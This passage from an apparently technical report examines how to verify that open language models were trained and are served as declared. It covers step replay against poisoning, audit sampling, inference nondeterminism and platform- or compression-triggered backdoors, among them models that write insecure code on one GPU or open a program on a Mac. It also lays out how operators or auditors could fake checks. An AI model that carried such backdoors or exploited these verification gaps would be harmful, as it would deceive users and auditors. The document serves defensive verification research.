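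No rerun matched bit for bit, but reruns on the standard Pile came closer than reruns on the dataset EleutherAI had declared in every setup the researcher tested with both. With 16 GPUs, the distance was 2.36 units for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the declared dataset. The researcher calls this convincing but not conclusive evidence that EleutherAI used the wrong dataset.

The way the GPUs divided the batch affected the distance more than the dataset did. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs, each computing one gradient per step. With fewer GPUs, each one processed several portions of the batch and added up the gradients. When the number of portions per GPU fell from 32 to 8, the distance for the standard Pile fell from 3.75 to 2.36. Changing the GPU type or the library versions made almost no difference. A fixed tolerance of 3 units would have accepted the wrong declaration in one setup and rejected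 the right one in another. The researcher could detect the error only by comparing two candidate datasets under the same conditions, and a verifier looking for a backdoor does not have the attacker's dataset to compare.

As a control, the researcher repeated the first 1,000 training steps of a 70-million-weight Pythia model whose declared dataset nobody doubts. The table lists the repeated run's distances from the published checkpoints.

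| Step | Declared data | Other version of the data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | None measurable |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7% |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 | 30% |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 | 7% |

After 1,000 steps, Pythia's usual checkpoint spacing, a rerun that used a different dataset throughout ended only 7 percent farther from the published weights than a rerun with the correct data. The angle between the correct-data rerun and the published weights implies that they were about 37 percent of the norm apart, if their norms were equal. At that spacing, measuring distance would not detect a few poisoned documents. Later stretches are probably easier to repeat, since these were the first steps of the run, when training is most sensitive.

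The same project shows why a verifier should inspect the files before relying on them. EleutherAI had uploaded the 2.8-billion-weight models in five generations, and in three of them the checkpoints of the standard version were corrupt. In one generation, every checkpoint was a copy of the finished model. EleutherAI is now repairing the files. Pythia Paths also found that, until February 2026, the two smallest models trained on deduplicated data were stored under the names of the standard ones. As a result, some of the PolyPythias comparisons between seeds at these sizes also compare different datasets.

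Outside groups have also repeated parts of Olmo 3's fine-tuning. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* reports a successful reproduction of the 7-billion-weight model, judged by a language model's grades of its answers. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* includes a rerun of the first 100 fine-tuning steps for the 32-billion-weight model, in the original data order. Neither release reports a comparison of weights.

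### How many steps to replay

If a verifier can replay single steps, random sampling reduces the work. Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, and tampering touched s steps. If replaying a bad step always exposes it, then

chance of catching the tampering = 1 − (1 − p)^s

A verifier who replays 1 percent of the steps has a 1 percent chance of catching a single bad step and a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 bad steps. The chance reaches 95 percent at about 300 bad steps. The table applies the formula to Open-1B's 80,957 steps.

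| Share replayed | Steps replayed | 1 bad step | 10 bad steps | 100 bad steps | 1,000 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 810 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 8,096 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 40,479 | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The developer decides how many steps to tamper with. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, and one step in the main phase of Open-1B's training used 1,152 text windows of 4,096 tokens each. If none of the documents were longer than a window, all 250 could fit into one step. A verifier who replayed 1 percent of the steps would then have a 1 percent chance of catching that step. If the developer spread the documents over 250 steps, the chance of catching at least one of those steps would be 92 percent.

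Concentrating the poison may weaken the backdoor, because the model could forget it during later training. This is least likely for poison added near the end of the run, so a verifier should replay the last steps in full and sample the rest. The verifier should choose the sample only after the developer has published the hashes, as in the proposed repairs to proof-of-learning.

Replays with a tolerance miss some bad steps. If a replay exposes a bad step only half the time, the verifier should halve p in the formula. Replaying 1 percent of the steps would then have a 39 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 bad steps.

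### Why checkpoint spacing still matters

Open-1B's checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor can directly redo only the first step after each one, for a total of 810 steps, or 1 percent of the run. To check any other step, the auditor has to recompute every step since the last checkpoint. Checking a random 1 percent of the steps would mean recomputing about 37 percent of the run.

Picking whole segments of 100 steps and comparing the hash after each segment is more efficient, but the s in the formula is then the number of segments that contain tampering. If 100 bad steps all fall in one segment, replaying 1 percent of the segments catches them 1 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when steps are picked individually.

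Donaghy and colleagues measured a speed of 42,100 tokens per second without hashing on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. If one H100 is an eighth as fast, it would need about 15 minutes to replay a step in the main phase, 25 hours for a segment and 2.4 years for the whole run. A home computer would usually take longer.

More frequent checkpoints would save auditors time but use more storage. Open-1B stores each weight in 2 bytes and its two optimizer averages in 4 bytes each, so a full checkpoint takes 1.61 billion × 10 bytes, or about 16 gigabytes. The next table gives the total storage for the run, and for a model with 70 billion weights trained for the same number of steps in the same formats. It assumes no compression and 32 bytes per hash.

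| What the developer stores | Open-1B | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| A hash for every step | 2.6 MB | 2.6 MB |
| Full state every 1,000 steps | 1.3 TB | 57 TB |
| Weights only, every 100 steps | 2.6 TB | 113 TB |
| Full state every 100 steps | 13 TB | 567 TB |
| Full state every step | 1.3 PB | 57 PB |

Many developers also keep a more precise copy of the weights during training, which would add 40 percent to each full checkpoint.

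Widely spaced checkpoints make an audit take longer. That is their only drawback when training uses exact arithmetic, but with ordinary arithmetic they also make the comparison less sensitive, as the Pythia experiment showed. Releases trained with ordinary arithmetic would therefore benefit most from closely spaced checkpoints, but the confirmed spacings for Pythia and the first OLMo are ten times as wide as Open-1B's.

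### The shared audit

Because a full replay takes years on one computer, Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing it among many auditors, each of whom certifies some of the steps. The idea comes from open-source software, where different users check different parts of a program. The final model is fully verified only when every step has a valid certificate. If auditors had checked 99 percent of the steps, 810 would remain, and one of them could contain tampering.

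Donaghy and colleagues do not report how much of the run anyone has checked. If volunteers pick steps at random, many will check the same ones. After 80,957 checks, as many as there are steps, they would have covered about 63 percent of the run. Covering all of it would take about 960,000 checks on average, or 12 per step. Assigning steps to auditors would avoid this duplication. Auditors could also pass intermediate states to one another, so the next person wouldn't have to start from a checkpoint 100 steps back. They could check each state they receive against the published hashes.

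The proposal also gives no reason to trust the auditors. Gensyn publishes the hash that a correct replay should produce, so a dishonest or lazy auditor can copy it without replaying anything. A developer could pose as many auditors and certify its own run this way. A report of a mismatch is easier to trust, because anyone can replay the same step and confirm it. The scheme therefore needs at least one honest auditor for every step.

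Suppose half the auditors are dishonest and an organizer assigns them to steps at random. With five auditors per step, about 3 percent of the steps, or 2,500, would have no honest check. Bringing the expected number of such steps below one would require 17 auditors per step. If all of them did their checks, they would use about 360,000 GPU-hours at the H100 speed estimated above, more than ten times as many as the original training. No number of auditors is enough if the developer can create unlimited false identities.

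An organizer could make copying harder by asking two auditors for something Gensyn has not published, such as a hash of the gradient on one small portion of the batch, and comparing their answers. If they disagreed, a referee like the one Arun and colleagues designed for paid training could recompute the disputed operation. Two auditors working for the same person could still give the same false answer, so the organizer would have to know who the auditors were and pair them at random.

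A verifier who does not want to rely on strangers can replay a private sample of training steps. With exact comparison, replaying 300 random steps gives a 95 percent chance of catching tampering that touched 1 percent of Open-1B's run, but only a 0.4 percent chance of catching a single tampered step. To be certain of catching that step, the verifier would have to repeat the whole run, as the auditor does in the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues.

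## Whether checked weights behave the same where they are run

A verifier who has replayed every training step and matched every hash knows which numbers are in the model file. But the answers users get also depend on inference, which means running the finished model. Inference rounds numbers just as training does, so the same file can give different answers on different chips, or on one chip at different times of day. These differences are usually harmless, but researchers have made models that behave well on one type of chip and badly on another.

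### Why the same weights give different answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and, in the simplest setting, picks the token with the highest one. If two tokens score 10.02 and 10.01, a rounding difference of 0.02 can change the choice. Each token affects the ones after it, so the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can have this effect. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps.

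Different chips add numbers in different orders, but answers also vary on a single chip. In 2025, Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together, rather than to timing, which rarely affects the forward pass. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software splits each long sum into parts. Splitting a sum differently changes the rounding, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

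Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. When they switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the new kernels took 42 seconds instead of 26.

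As with repeated training runs, this variation hardly shows in accuracy. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With ordinary settings, the load changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions on 790 problems and its final answers on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

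Compression changes the weights themselves. To save memory, operators often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In the simplest method, the compressed weight is

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

where s is the gap between permitted values. If s is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Such changes are much larger than ordinary rounding differences. Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes confirms where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

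### The cost of repeatable answers

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one of them multiplied matrices at a peak rate 63 percent below that of NVIDIA's standard library. When a single request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the server had to use the slow kernels for every request in the batch, and its total output fell by 56 percent.

Later software keeps the fast kernels and controls what reaches them. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a system that always gives the kernels batches of the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses padding and produced 15 to 324 percent more output than batch-invariant kernels. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, fixes in advance the few values that determine which kernel the software picks. The table compares running times, including those of the repeatable modes built into vLLM and SGLang,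 two widely used inference programs.

| Method | Time relative to ordinary inference |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | 1.6 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, as measured in *BlockLock* | More than 2 times |
| vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
| BlockLock | 1.05 to 1.07 times |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the server could answer them.

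A mode labelled deterministic may still allow some variation. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatched scores in both vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes when other conditions changed, such as how the server divided a long prompt or whether it reused work from an earlier request. Xin and colleagues found no mismatches in either mode when the model always took the highest-scoring token, but they compared only the first 16 tokens of each answer. When SGLang chose tokens at random from a fixed seed, its answers changed if another request in the batch used a different sampling method. Operators who need repeatable answers should therefore test for them under realistic traffic.

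Even when these methods work, the answers match only when the model, hardware, software and settings are all the same. Getting matching answers from an A100 and a Mac would require arithmetic that is bitwise reproducible across hardware, like the arithmetic used to train Open-1B.

Repeatable inference also matters for checking reinforcement learning, because a verifier must repeat the inference that produced a training batch to rebuild it. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 randomly sampled answers from each of three models, batching them with different requests. Every answer matched bit for bit, though output was 8 to 16 percent lower than with ordinary settings. Step replay could therefore cover this kind of training too, provided the verifier has the same hardware as the developer.

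### Backdoors that depend on the platform

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on 23 platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs, Apple computers and several makers' server processors, and compared the numbers passed between the model's layers. Most platforms already differed after the first layer, and the differences grew with each layer. Only two pairs of platforms, one with Intel processors and one with AMD processors, stayed indistinguishable throughout.

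The researchers then showed that a planted edit can turn these differences into a trigger, so that the platform itself activates the backdoor and the prompt needs no special phrase. In one test, an edited Qwen3-4B began each answer with an invisible character meant to identify the platform. The character was correct 92 to 99 percent of the time across five combinations of platforms. The hardest pair to tell apart was the H100 and H200, two closely related NVIDIA GPUs.

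A more harmful version made Qwen3-8B write insecure code much more often on an A100, the target, than on an H200, which stood in for the auditor's machine. On the same difficult programming tasks, the model produced vulnerable code 49.0 percent of the time on the A100 and 15.7 percent on the H200. Before the researchers trained it to write insecure code, the rate was 11.8 percent. The model's scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than 2 percentage points.

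Some simple defences worked against the invisible character. Running the model with 32-bit numbers, or setting the smallest 10 percent of its weights to zero, cut the share of prompts on which both platforms gave their assigned characters from 100 percent to below 1 percent. General benchmark scores changed by less than one point. Adding random noise to the weights was less reliable, and at one noise level the backdoor still worked on 65 percent of prompts. Loose and colleagues did not test these defences on the insecure-code model or against an attacker who prepared for them. Using 32-bit arithmetic also makes inference considerably slower.

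CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that replied politely to a greeting on an A100 but opened the calculator on a Mac, although the weight files on both machines had the same hash. Compression can also be a trigger. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) made translation models that never confused friendly and enemy forces in 16-bit tests but swapped them in up to 85 percent of cases after compression.

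All these models contain planted edits. There is no known reason for ordinary rounding differences to correlate with insecure code or a command to open a program, so an honest training run is very unlikely to produce such a backdoor by accident. An exact check of the whole training run would expose the undeclared training used to plant one. The danger is greater when the check allows a tolerance, because if the edit fits inside it, the verifier has to rely on testing the model's behaviour, and a platform-dependent backdoor can pass those tests on the verifier's machine.

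### Checking answers against a tolerance

A user who sends requests to someone else's server also cannot be sure that the operator is running the checked weights. The operator could save money by secretly compressing the model. Comparing the server's complete answers with those from the checked weights would raise too many false alarms. If each token had a 98 percent chance of matching, independently of the others, a 200-token answer from an honest operator would match in full less than 2 percent of the time.

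*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares answers one token at a time. The verifier feeds the prompt and the operator's answer into a trusted copy of the model, so each comparison starts from the text the operator's model wrote. The rest of the answer can therefore still be compared after an early mismatch. Step replay gets the same advantage by starting from the developer's own checkpoint.

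Most services choose tokens partly at random by adding random numbers to the scores. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same numbers. The verifier can then calculate how far the operator's token c fell short of the verifier's own choice v:

difference = (score of v + T · g_v) − (score of c + T · g_c)

Here g_v and g_c are the random numbers for the two tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The difference is zero when the tokens match, as they did more than 98 percent of the time for honest servers. The verifier caps very large differences, averages over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

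The next table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from both A100s and H200s. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a wrongly configured server scored higher than an honest batch of the same size, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The cache is the model's stored record of the text so far.

| Tokens checked | Weights compressed to 4 bits (%) | Cache compressed to 8 bits (%) | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 (%) |
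|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 52.8 |
| 300 | 99.9 | 92.2 | 55.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 62.4 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |

If the operator also sends a short summary of the model's internal numbers, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression with a score above 99.9 percent. This version checks the model's calculations but not whether the operator chose the tokens honestly.

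Honest inference runs take far less compute to collect than honest training runs. A rank test at a 1 percent false-alarm rate needs 99 honest runs, which would take about 1.5 million A100-hours when training a 7-billion-weight model. For inference, the same test with 99 batches of 10,000 tokens needs 990,000 tokens, close to the million that Karvonen and colleagues collected for each configuration. They put the price of generating a million tokens at a few dollars. A verifier can therefore measure the null distribution separately for every model and type of GPU, and again after each software update.

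Someone still has to decide which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average difference was 0.06, even though the weights and settings were correct, compared with 0.05 when the weights were compressed to 4 bits. Both averages leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling rules excluded. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the main honest set because including them would have made real faults harder to detect. The small temperature change was also hard to detect when they combined different GPUs, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier's hardware and software matched the operator's.

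The researchers also tried the method on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One scored close to the uncompressed model and another close to an 8-bit version, in line with what each advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. These tests used a temperature of zero, which requires no shared seed. A dishonest operator could pass them by running the correct model only for requests at that temperature.

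Matching the operator's hardware makes the check more sensitive to compression but can cause it to miss platform-dependent backdoors. If the operator and the verifier both run a FloatDoor model on A100s, both copies will write the same insecure code and the difference between them will be close to zero. A verifier using an H200 would probably see large differences at the tokens where the code becomes insecure. Averaging could hide a few such tokens, so the verifier should also look for rare, large differences. In a test with a simulated fault that affected 1 percent of tokens, this method detected the fault using 10,000 tokens, while the ordinary average did not. Nobody appears to have tried it on a platform-dependent backdoor.

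### What to fix and test on the deployment platform

A training check covers the weights in the format the developer published. An operator who compresses those weights should keep the conversion settings and a hash of the result, so that others can repeat the conversion. The operator also needs to record the chip, the number of GPUs, the number format, the software versions and any deterministic mode. Safety tests apply to that combination, so changing any part of it is a reason to run them again.

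A verifier can detect a backdoor with few tests on a platform where it has a strong effect. Suppose the verifier knows that a clean model writes vulnerable code on 11.8 percent of tasks, as in the FloatDoor experiment, and rejects any model that does so on at least four tasks out of ten. If the tasks are independent, the verifier would wrongly reject a clean model about 2 percent of the time and correctly reject the backdoored model on the A100 about 81 percent of the time. On the H200, the backdoored model wrote vulnerable code on only 15.7 percent of tasks, so the verifier would need about 600 tasks for similar reliability.

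This works only if the tests include the harmful behaviour. A backdoor that also required a secret phrase would pass the tests on every platform. Developers who publish weights cannot test every machine people will run them on, so operators have to do some of this testing.
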